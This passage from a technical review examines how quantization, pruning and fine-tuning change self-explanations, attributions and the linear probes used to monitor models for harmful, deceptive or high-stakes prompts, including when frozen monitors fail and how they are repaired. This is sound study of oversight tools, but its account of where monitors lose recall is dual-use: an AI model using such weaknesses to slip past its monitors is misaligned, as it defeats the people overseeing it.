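How much a model's internal directions change probably depends most on the weights its training starts from. There is no reason to expect a student trained from random weights to share its teacher's directions. The two models would probably resemble McCann's separately trained copies, if they even have the same width. Training that starts from the original's weights tends to change the directions less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models that developers had trained further without shrinking them, some on the outputs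 of a stronger model and some as chat assistants. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC of frozen probes hardly changed.

A probe that is off by an angle θ still picks up cos θ of the separation between the two classes, which is 82% at 35°. A strong signal can therefore stay easy to read even when the angle looks alarming, but a weak signal is more easily lost. Retraining can also rebuild a computation from different heads and layers, in which case rotating the old probe will not recover the old circuit.

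## Explanations of a compressed model's answers

A compressed model can reach the same answer as the original through a different computation, so an accurate explanation of one model's answer may be wrong for the other. People who rely on explanations can rarely notice this, because they see only the answer and the reasons given for it. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses someone a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the lender took those reasons from the original model but used a compressed version to make the decision, the reasons could be wrong even though both models would have refused the loan.

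Experiments on language models have covered explanations the model writes itself and attributions, which score the words of the prompt. Both change modestly on average after compression, but a few models show large changes. The averages are hard to interpret because the usual measures are also affected by changes in the model's confidence that are unrelated to whether the explanation is right.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

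An explanation can be faithful (true to what the model did), plausible (convincing to a reader) and stable. A stable explanation changes little when something else changes, such as the random seed of the explanation method or the precision of the model's weights.

A changed explanation is not necessarily a worse one, because compression can change how a model decides. Suppose the original model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's debts and secondarily because of a short credit history. After compression, the model still refuses the loan, but the credit history matters more than the debts. A faithful explanation must now give the credit history as the main reason. An explanation that still gave the debts as the main reason would be stable and probably just as plausible, but it would be false.

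An explanation method can also easily be stable without being faithful at all. A method that always highlighted the first word of the prompt would be perfectly stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim about stability means little until someone has checked it with more than one explanation method, because the result depends on the method as well as the model.

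Comparing explanations of the original and compressed models tests whether the original's explanations carry over. They may not, even when the compressed model is still readable, meaning that a new explanation can be faithful to it. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) found this with image classifiers. After one network was quantized to 8 bits, its maps of important image regions had a correlation of only 0.23 with the original's, but they did about as well on a test of faithfulness.

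### Explanations that models write themselves

Wang and colleagues ran the main study of self-explanations under quantization. They quantized six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion weights, to 4 or 8 bits using GPTQ, AWQ and a simpler rounding method from the bitsandbytes library. The models then explained their answers on five datasets, whose tasks included news classification, medical fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models wrote counterfactuals as well as plain-language justifications, which took the form of step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Whether such reasoning is reliable in distilled models is a separate question.

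Quantization lowered the quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% on automatic measures, such as similarity to explanations written by people. Faithfulness fell by an average of 3.9% for the justifications and 1.5% for the counterfactuals, and it fell less in the larger models than in the smaller ones. In a small additional experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the models to list the words that had mattered most to their answers. The faithfulness of these lists fell by an average of 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

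Some quantized models scored better than their originals, but their explanations were not always better. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote counterfactuals for the sentence-pair task, 64.8% of them changed the model's answer as intended. After 4-bit GPTQ quantization, the share rose to 68.6%, but the edits also grew from 37% to 57% of the length of the original text, and a larger edit is more likely to change any model's answer. Since a counterfactual is supposed to be the smallest edit that works, the quantized model's explanations were arguably worse.

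Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations from three of the Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. They report that quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%. The ratings they publish for individual models suggest a larger drop for counterfactuals, whose average trustworthiness fell from 3.90 in the original models to 3.16 in the quantized ones. The results varied a good deal, and raters found one 8-bit model's justifications slightly more trustworthy than the original's. The sample was small, at 30 inputs.

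These ratings measure plausibility. The raters saw only text, so they could not know whether an explanation matched what the model had done. If quantized models' explanations are less convincing, users may at least trust them less. That is safer than if the explanations became less faithful but stayed just as persuasive.

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could rate the explanations in place of people, which could save an auditor money. None of the three models they tried gave ratings that had a statistically significant correlation with the human ones. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, gave most of the justifications close to full marks for trustworthiness whether or not they came from a quantized model.

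### Two tests of whether a self-explanation is faithful

The biasing-feature test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, a model fails the test if it switches from "neutral" to "contradiction" because the prompt suggested that answer, but its explanation only discusses the meaning of the sentences.

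CC-SHAP, which doesn't require a hint, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the text of the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are from −1 to 1. In one of the sentence pairs, the model reads that a choir is singing in a church and must decide whether it follows that the ceiling has cracks. The score is high if "cracks" has the most influence on both the answer and the explanation, and lower if the explanation depends mainly on "choir". The test measures consistency, so an explanation could draw on the right words and still describe their role wrongly.

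On the biasing-feature test, about 13% of verdicts changed on average after quantization. 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful, and 4.7% went from unfaithful to faithful. Because these changes partly offset each other, the share of faithful explanations fell by less than 4 points.

Just over half of that fall comes from one model, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B. The average drop is 3.4 points across 84 comparisons between a quantized model and its original on one dataset, and about 1.6 points without that version. The typical effect of quantization was therefore smaller than the 3.4-point average, and the worst case was far larger.

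That worst case also shows how hard the tests are to interpret. These are the results for the model on the sentence-pair task:

| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Faithful on the biasing-feature test | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| CC-SHAP | 0.819 | 0.895 |

The quantized model was more accurate, and its explanations were more consistent with its answers, but it did much worse on the biasing-feature test. One possible reason is that it had become easier to sway. The share of explanations that pass the test is

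$$r = 1 - a \cdot u$$

where a is the share of answers that the hint changes and u is the share of those cases in which the explanation leaves the hint out. If the explanations never mention the hint, u is 1, and a pass rate of 90% means that the hint changed 10% of the answers. A pass rate of 41.8% would then mean that it changed 58%. The whole drop could come from a model that follows hints more often and is no worse at reporting them. An auditor should worry about that too, but it is a problem with the model's behaviour, and a behavioural test could find it without looking at any explanations.

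The opposite pattern also occurs. When Wang and colleagues quantized Llama3-70B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, its CC-SHAP score on the same task fell from 0.741 to 0.278, while its pass rate on the biasing-feature test fell only from 87.0% to 83.4%. In about a third of the 84 comparisons, the two scores moved in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one of the tests could easily reach a different conclusion from one who used the other.

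### Attributions after removing attention layers

Tropeano and colleagues studied attributions in pruned models by removing up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights and 32 or 36 layers. At each step they used LIME and Kernel SHAP to score the words of 200 prompts from each of eight datasets. They averaged the results over three random seeds because both methods involve chance. They computed new attributions on each pruned model, so their main measurements concern readability.

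To measure faithfulness, they removed or kept the highest-scoring words and recorded the model's confidence in its original answer. Comprehensiveness is the average loss of confidence when the top words are missing:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|\beta|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\beta|}\big[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Sufficiency is the average loss when only the top words remain:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|\beta|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\beta|}\big[m(x) - m(r_k)\big]$$

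Here m(x) is the model's confidence given the full prompt x, r_k is the set of top words at step k, and β is the set of cut-offs, which ran from the top 10% of tokens to the top 50%. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that matter should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be nearly enough to produce the answer.

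The two measures can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough for the model to call the review negative. An explanation that picks out only "awful" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone produces the same answer. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the model still calls the review negative when "awful" is removed and "terrible" remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

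Pruning eight layers from a model usually lowered its accuracy by less than 0.06. Even so, Tropeano and colleagues judged that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This included every combination for Mistral and the two Qwen models, but only half of those for Llama-3.

The scores could also change abruptly. These are the LIME results for Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

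| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

With one layer removed, both measures suggest that the explanations have stopped working, but with four removed, both are almost back to normal. Those four include the layer removed first, so its loss cannot have done lasting damage to the explanations. An auditor who tested only the first pruned version would reach a very different conclusion from one who tested only the second. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that scores fluctuate more on tasks with short answers, because the model's confidence then depends on only one or two tokens.

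They also measured plausibility by asking four people to mark the relevant words in a sample of the prompts. The overlap between these words and the attributions declined only slightly as layers were removed. The human benchmark was rough, since the annotators often disagreed about which words were relevant.

Tropeano and colleagues infer from this that pruning can leave explanations convincing while making them less true to the model. That would be bad for an audit, because the reader would get no warning. But comprehensiveness uses an attribution only to decide which words to remove. When a pruned model's attributions rank the words much as before, a lower score mostly reflects a change in how the model responds when those words are removed. The model may rely on them less, or it may be less confident.

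### How confidence distorts the scores

Suppose the original model is 95% confident in an answer, and removing the key words lowers its confidence to 45%. The comprehensiveness score, which is the drop in confidence, is 0.50. If a pruned model starts at 70% and removing the same words also lowers its confidence to 45%, the score is 0.25. The attribution picked out the right words both times, but the pruned model's score is half the original's.

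Compression could lower comprehensiveness without changing which answer the model prefers for any prompt or which words matter most. For example, if compression halved every logit on a question with two possible answers, a confidence of 0.95 with the important words and 0.45 without them would become about 0.81 and 0.47. Comprehensiveness would fall from 0.50 to 0.34.

Lower confidence tends to reduce sufficiency too, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both calculated by subtracting from the same starting value. An attribution then looks worse on comprehensiveness but better on sufficiency. For example, removing 12 attention layers from Qwen-3 8B lowered its accuracy on TweetEval, a tweet sentiment task, from 0.656 to 0.636. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.228 to 0.100, and sufficiency fell from 0.230 to 0.072. If the attributions had simply become less accurate, sufficiency should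 have risen.

Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that falling confidence may explain part of their result, and their other measurements support this. Pruning could worsen calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of answers it gets right, in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. So confidence often changed in ways that could not be seen from accuracy.

The distortion can also make a damaged model look good. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 lowered its accuracy on TweetEval from 0.520 to 0.350, close to what guessing among the three possible answers would give. Its comprehensiveness rose from 0.016 to 0.272, which, taken at face value, would mean that its explanations had become far more faithful.

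Confidence is not the only problem with comparing scores across models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate another with two simple models that each add up four inputs:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the first model's inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it depends mainly on one input. A compressed model that spread its reliance over more words than the original would score lower, even if its attributions were perfect and its confidence were unchanged.

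The highest achievable comprehensiveness score varies widely between real models. Edin and colleagues searched for the best score that any ordering of the words could achieve. On the same dataset, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models on such scores without allowing for this difference. Two of Edin's co-authors, Maria Maistro and Tuukka Ruotsalo, later worked on the pruning study, which also used the raw scores.

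Researchers have proposed normalised scores, including those in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), but these can introduce distortions of their own. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that weaker models scored better on raw sufficiency and that normalisation removed this trend. After normalisation, however, one simple model scored very high on a sentiment task because its confidence was often only between 0.5 and 0.7.

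Explanations of pruned models may still be less faithful than before, but the drop in comprehensiveness is not enough to show that they are. The reassuring result from Rabbi and colleagues calls for the same caution, because their faithfulness test also tracks the model's confidence as parts of an image are removed or restored.

Tropeano and colleagues also compared the 5, 10 and 20 highest-scoring words before and after pruning, which gives a sturdier result because it doesn't use the size of the confidence drop. For Mistral on a set of school science questions, the LIME lists were almost identical after one layer was removed and differed more as further layers were removed. Most other models and tasks showed a similar trend. An explanation of the original model's answers is therefore a reasonable guide to a lightly pruned model and a worse one to a heavily pruned model.

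### Whether larger and smaller models use the same words

Companies can also save money by switching to a smaller model from the same family. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, compared which words influenced the answers of Llama-2 models with 70, 13 and 7 billion weights. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models were 91.1%, 88.3% and 85.5% accurate, respectively.

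For each prompt, Rai and colleagues took each model's three most important words and calculated the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of different words in both. Two lists of three score 0.2 if they share one word and 0.5 if they share two. On the sentence task, the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.193 with LIME and 0.344 with SHAP. Random picks from a prompt of 25 words, about the average length in the study, would score about 0.08. The lists therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but with LIME they typically shared only about one of their three words.

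This is weak evidence about compression, because Meta trained each Llama-2 model separately instead of compressing the largest one. Rai and colleagues also ran each comparison three times and got nearly the same averages. The averages are therefore reproducible, but the repeats don't show how closely a single model's top three words would match from one run to the next.

The smaller models' stated confidence was also less accurate. When Rai and colleagues asked for a percentage, the stated confidence of the model with 7 billion weights averaged 99% on the sentence task, but its answers were right 85.5% of the time. The largest model's stated confidence averaged 89.8%, and its answers were right 91.1% of the time. A user who switched to a smaller model and still relied on stated confidence would get a less useful warning of possible errors. Here too, separate training could explain the difference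 between the models.

The study includes one compressed model, DistilBERT, which was distilled from the older language model BERT. According to LIME, the two models' sets of three most important words had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.45 on the sentence task and 0.52 on a task of spotting duplicate questions. According to SHAP, the coefficients were 0.36 and 0.30. LIME thus suggests that the models usually share about two of their top three words, and SHAP suggests fewer. For the Llama-2 models, however, SHAP found more agreement than LIME, which supports Elangovan and Ting's argument that one attribution method is not enough. With either method, an auditor who had approved BERT partly because of the words it relied on would need to repeat that check on DistilBERT.

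## Probes that read a compressed model's activations

Developers now use probes both to study models and to monitor live traffic for misuse. The usual alternative for monitoring is a second language model that reads every prompt and answer, which takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less because it reuses activations that the main model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for low-compute misuse monitors. A probe that reads the prompt can also raise an alarm before the model starts to answer. The paper cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes or deceptive conversations, often earlier than classifiers that read text.

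Unlike a classifier that reads text, which can move to a new model unchanged, a probe depends on the activations of one particular model. A developer who fits a probe to the 16-bit version of a model and then serves a 4-bit version is therefore relying on the probe to still work after compression. In experiments so far, ordinary quantization has done little harm to probes that were not refitted, further training has done them a lot of harm, and heavy pruning has hurt even refitted probes. Most of this evidence comes from small models and average scores.

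### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models and ran the same probes again. The four monitors detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan fitted probes at six depths, five times at each depth, using a different sample of the training examples each time.

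Five of the twelve changes were forms of quantization: rounding to 8 bits and rounding to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library, GPTQ, AWQ, and a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The other seven involved fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Duan used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones. Three versions kept the extra weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one trained them on top of a 4-bit model (QLoRA).

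This gave 2,520 results, each comparing one probe's AUC before and after one change. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the change as a failure.

| Change to the model | Results | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit rounding (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
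| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can change it. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to stop AI agents from leaking private information, reports a similar pattern. Its probes worked about equally well at 4, 8 and 16 bits, but probes trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers when applied to the version trained to follow instructions.

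The results also varied widely by monitor. Across all twelve changes, the monitor for personal information had large drops in 57% of its results, compared with only 8% for the monitor that tells unsafe requests from similar safe ones. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text containing personal information.

The high figure for QLoRA may come from the training data rather than the 4-bit weights. Duan trained the 4-bit models only on safety data, whereas the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data. That mismatch could explain the entire difference between 43% and 54%.

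### What the benchmark leaves open

The 840 quantization results come from only seven quantized models, two made from Gemma and five from Qwen. The five repeats of each probe share most of their training examples and all of their test prompts, so they are far from independent. Neither the Gemma nor the Qwen model has more than about 7 billion weights, and all the probes are linear.

None of the five quantization methods rotates the activations, so their reassuring results don't apply to methods such as QuaRot, which breaks frozen probes by merging a rotation into the model's weights.

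The use of AUC is a further problem. A monitor that scans a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms, so operators need to run monitors at very low false-alarm rates. AUC averages over all possible rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}(f)\,df$$

Here f is the false-alarm rate and recall(f) is the share of harmful prompts the monitor catches at that rate. False-alarm rates from 0 to 1% cover only a hundredth of the range of integration. If recall fell from 100% to 50% in that range and stayed the same elsewhere, AUC would drop by 0.005, slightly less than the median drop for GPTQ and AWQ.

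Duan also measured recall at fixed false-alarm rates, and it fell more than AUC did. For the high-stakes monitor, median AUC fell by 0.014, while median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. These figures pool all twelve changes, and two thirds of the results come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much quantization alone lowers recall. The recall figure is also imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm.

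### Repairing a probe without new labels

When Duan refitted probes on the changed models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The original probes therefore carried over poorly to these models, but new probes could still read most of the information from the activations.

Refitting requires labelled examples, which can be expensive for something like deception. Duan therefore tried realignment, which needs only unlabelled prompts. The auditor runs the same prompts through the original and changed models and records both sets of activations. The next step is to find a matrix A that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible, for instance by minimising

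$$\sum_i \lVert A x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where x_i is the original model's activation on prompt i and x′_i is the changed model's. The auditor then applies A to each new activation before passing it to the old probe. If the change were a pure rotation, like McCann's between separately trained models, A would simply rotate the activations back.

Duan tested realignment on 216 results from fine-tuned models. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a fairly loose standard, but the typical recovery was much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

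There is a limit to what realignment can do. The realigned probe's score is

$$w \cdot (A x') = (A^\top w) \cdot x'$$

which is the score of an ordinary linear probe with weights Aᵀw on the changed model. Realignment therefore cannot beat the best linear probe that someone could fit to that model directly. It saves the cost of labels, but it cannot bring back information that compression has removed.

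The repair also requires the original model's activations. Anyone can get these for a model with public weights, but only the developer can get them for a closed model. An auditor still needs some labelled examples to check that the repair worked.

Duan trained a predictor to rank which probes to check first, using information available before the model changes, such as a probe's original AUC and how far apart the two classes lie. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by this ranking identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rules did.

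### Probes built on distances to shared examples

Another approach is to build a probe that doesn't depend on the model's own axes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and described every new activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

$$r_k(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot a_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a_k\rVert}\right)$$

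Here x is the new activation and a_k is the activation for anchor k. With 300 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. Rotating the prompt and anchor activations together doesn't change the angles. In the "global" version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match one model's layers to another's.

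Anchored probes can work even when moved between separately trained models. On two datasets for detecting unsafe answers, anchored probes moved from another model had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for those fitted to the target model. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance on trivia questions, although the two models have the same width and depth.

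Transfer sometimes failed badly, however. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem had an AUROC of 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while one fitted to GPT-OSS-20B itself had 0.787. The direction of transfer also mattered. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion worked almost as well as the larger model's own. Probes moved to the 1-billion model, as they would be if someone replaced a larger model with it, were close to chance, though even that model's own probe had an AUROC of only 0.682.

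Bakker and Louizos also tested quantization, using the same unsafe-or-merely-similar requests as Duan. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for frozen probes:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
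| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model agree with Duan's, but the smaller model's ordinary probes lost noticeably more. Most of that loss came from one of the six layers tested. If all of it came from that layer, the probe there lost about 22 points at 4 bits and would be a poor monitor, even though the average across the six layers looks tolerable.

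The anchored probes that combined six layers lost almost nothing. Anchored probes on single layers lost nearly as much as ordinary ones, so the benefit probably came mostly from combining layers, which reduces the damaged layer's influence. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, so it can't confirm this.

The test took the anchors' activations from the original model, even when the prompts' activations came from the quantized one. This works only if the two models' axes still align. For a model with a merged rotation, the auditor would have to run the anchors through the compressed model too, because angles between activations from the two models would be meaningless.

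The same study compares LoRA and QLoRA more fairly, because it used the same kind of training data for both. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 9.3 to 9.8 points after QLoRA and 8.0 to 9.7 after LoRA. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they lost 4.8 to 5.8 points after QLoRA and 5.1 to 8.1 after LoRA. Fine-tuning clearly hurts frozen probes, but starting from a 4-bit model doesn't seem to make the loss consistently larger.

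### How often verdicts change without compression

Some of a probe's verdicts change even without compression. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of prompts at once (the batch size), so a model's activations depend slightly on how busy the server is.

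*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format affect probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. It tested a 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16. The probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether text messages were spam.

When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts (about one in 1,300) changed between runs. Studies of compression can treat this rate as a noise floor, because changes of that size occur without compression. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005 at any position, so Duan's median losses of 0.002 to 0.006 are small but probably real. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks.

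The flips went about equally in both directions, so a monitor would gain roughly as many false alarms as it lost detections. Quantization may cause less balanced flips, because its errors tend to point in particular directions and can shift many scores the same way.

Most changes in the probes' verdicts did not show up in average accuracy. When probes read the twentieth generated token, accuracy differed between runs by an average of 0.31 percentage points, but 2.8% of verdicts changed. To check whether a monitor still makes the same decisions, an auditor has to compare them one by one.

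A number format can also break a probe completely. The largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504, and some activations in Gemma-3-4B exceed it. In Khatri's fp16 runs of that model, every activation from the middle layer onwards became "not a number". Khatri excluded these runs from the results. The bf16 format also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range, and it caused no such failure.

### Why the generated text is the weak point

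Almost all changed verdicts on generated text came from cases where the two runs had produced different words. By the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not.

A model's choice of words is much more sensitive to batch size than a probe's verdict is. In bf16, a new batch size changed 2.1% of the models' first tokens and 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on prompts. To choose a token, a model compares scores for more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often nearly tied, while a probe makes one yes-or-no decision, usually with some margin. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, a new batch size never changed a token or a verdict, which is a good reason for auditors to use them when they need a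 reproducible result.

The probes were no less accurate on text that had diverged. They became less accurate at later tokens whether or not the runs had diverged, so more of their scores lay close to the cut-off. A change of wording was then enough to move some of those scores across the cut-off.

Compression disturbs a model much more than a change of batch size does, so a compressed model's answers should diverge from the original's sooner and more often. Khatri did not test this, because the study left the weights unquantized. In Khatri's tasks the correct verdict depended only on the input, since a message is spam whatever the model writes after it. But when a monitor looks for harmful answers, the correct verdict can change with the answer. If the original model refuses a harmful request and the compressed one complies, a probe that flags only the compressed model's answer is right both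 times, so the different verdicts don't show that compression made the probe less accurate. To test the probe on its own, an auditor can feed the same written answer to both models.

Duan's benchmark avoids this problem because its probes read only prompts, so its reassuring result for quantization doesn't extend to monitors that read responses. In a small additional check of 12 results, AUC fell by 0.082 when probes read responses and by 0.030 when they read prompts.

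### Recognising danger at 8 and 4 bits

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, examined quantized models without training a probe on labelled prompts. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an activation makes the model more ready to produce. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activation affect the final layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts:

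$$J_\ell = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and passing the result through the model's output layer ranks the tokens in the vocabulary. Prosvirnin and colleagues took the top 100 tokens at each layer, at the last position of the prompt, and counted how many appeared on a fixed list of 170 words related to refusal, risk and illegality. They used AUC to measure how well this count separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The harmless prompts contained alarming words, so that a model could not score well just by reacting to vocabulary.

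The test used a lens recomputed for each quantized model, so it measures how readable each model's activations are. At 8 bits, the AUC moved by at most 0.011 in any of the six models. At 4 bits, it moved by at most 0.006 in four models but fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest. Small models were also more fragile in Bakker and Louizos' quantization test.

The sixth model was a version of Qwen3-4B altered to stop it refusing requests. Its AUC rose from 0.593 to about 0.679 at 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the alteration, which had depended on a precise edit to the weights. The model's behaviour changed little, if at all. The share of the 313 dangerous prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of nine prompts, and the model still refused none of the 313.

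A second word list measured willingness to comply. At 4 bits, its words became relatively more common on dangerous prompts in three Qwen3 models, raising the list's AUC by 0.038 to 0.048. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that growing compliance is the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural tests don't support this. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 6.7% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B. The internal change could still be an early warning of weakness against other attacks. It could also reflect a change in the wording of refusals, since polite refusals contain many of the same words.

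### Lie detection after pruning

Pruning is the clearest case of compression making activations harder to read. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Wanda, then fitted new probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", on six topics, each with a negated version. The researchers trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth.

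| Type of probe | Original model | Half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Difference between class averages | 90.2% | 74.9% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% |
| Truth and polarity direction | 93.2% | 85.6% |

Contrast-consistent search learns from pairs of opposite statements without labels showing which is true. After pruning, it did little better than guessing. The strongest method, truth and polarity direction, also accounts for whether a statement is negated. Logistic regression lost 7 to 8 points on two other models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

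The choice of probe explains some of the loss. On negated statements about cities, logistic regression was right 72% of the time on the pruned Llama-3.1 model, while a probe based on the difference between class averages was right 95% of the time. The activations still contained the information, but the rule logistic regression had learned from the other topics no longer worked on this one.

The pruned model also became worse at other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 60.5% on yes-or-no questions about short passages, and from 76.2% to 65.4% on a commonsense test. If pruning destroyed the model's knowledge of where Bhopal is, no probe could recover it, and we could learn little about lie detection from the probe's failure. A better test would use only statements that the pruned model can still judge correctly when asked. A model this badly damaged would probably fail its developer's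 benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about compressed models that pass them.

Fu and colleagues also measured how well each layer separates true statements from false ones. For each dimension of the activation, they divided the variance between the two classes by the variance within them, then averaged over all d dimensions:

$$\text{separability}_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\text{between-class variance}_j}{\text{within-class variance}_j}$$

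Suppose true statements average 2 on some dimension, false ones average 0, and each class has a variance of 4. With equal numbers of each, the between-class variance is 1, so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 0.25. If pruning moves the averages to 1.5 and 0.5, the ratio falls to about 0.06. In the real model, separability was highest around layers 10 to 15 at every level of pruning. It changed fairly little as the share of weights removed rose from 20% to 50%, but had fallen sharply by 65%.

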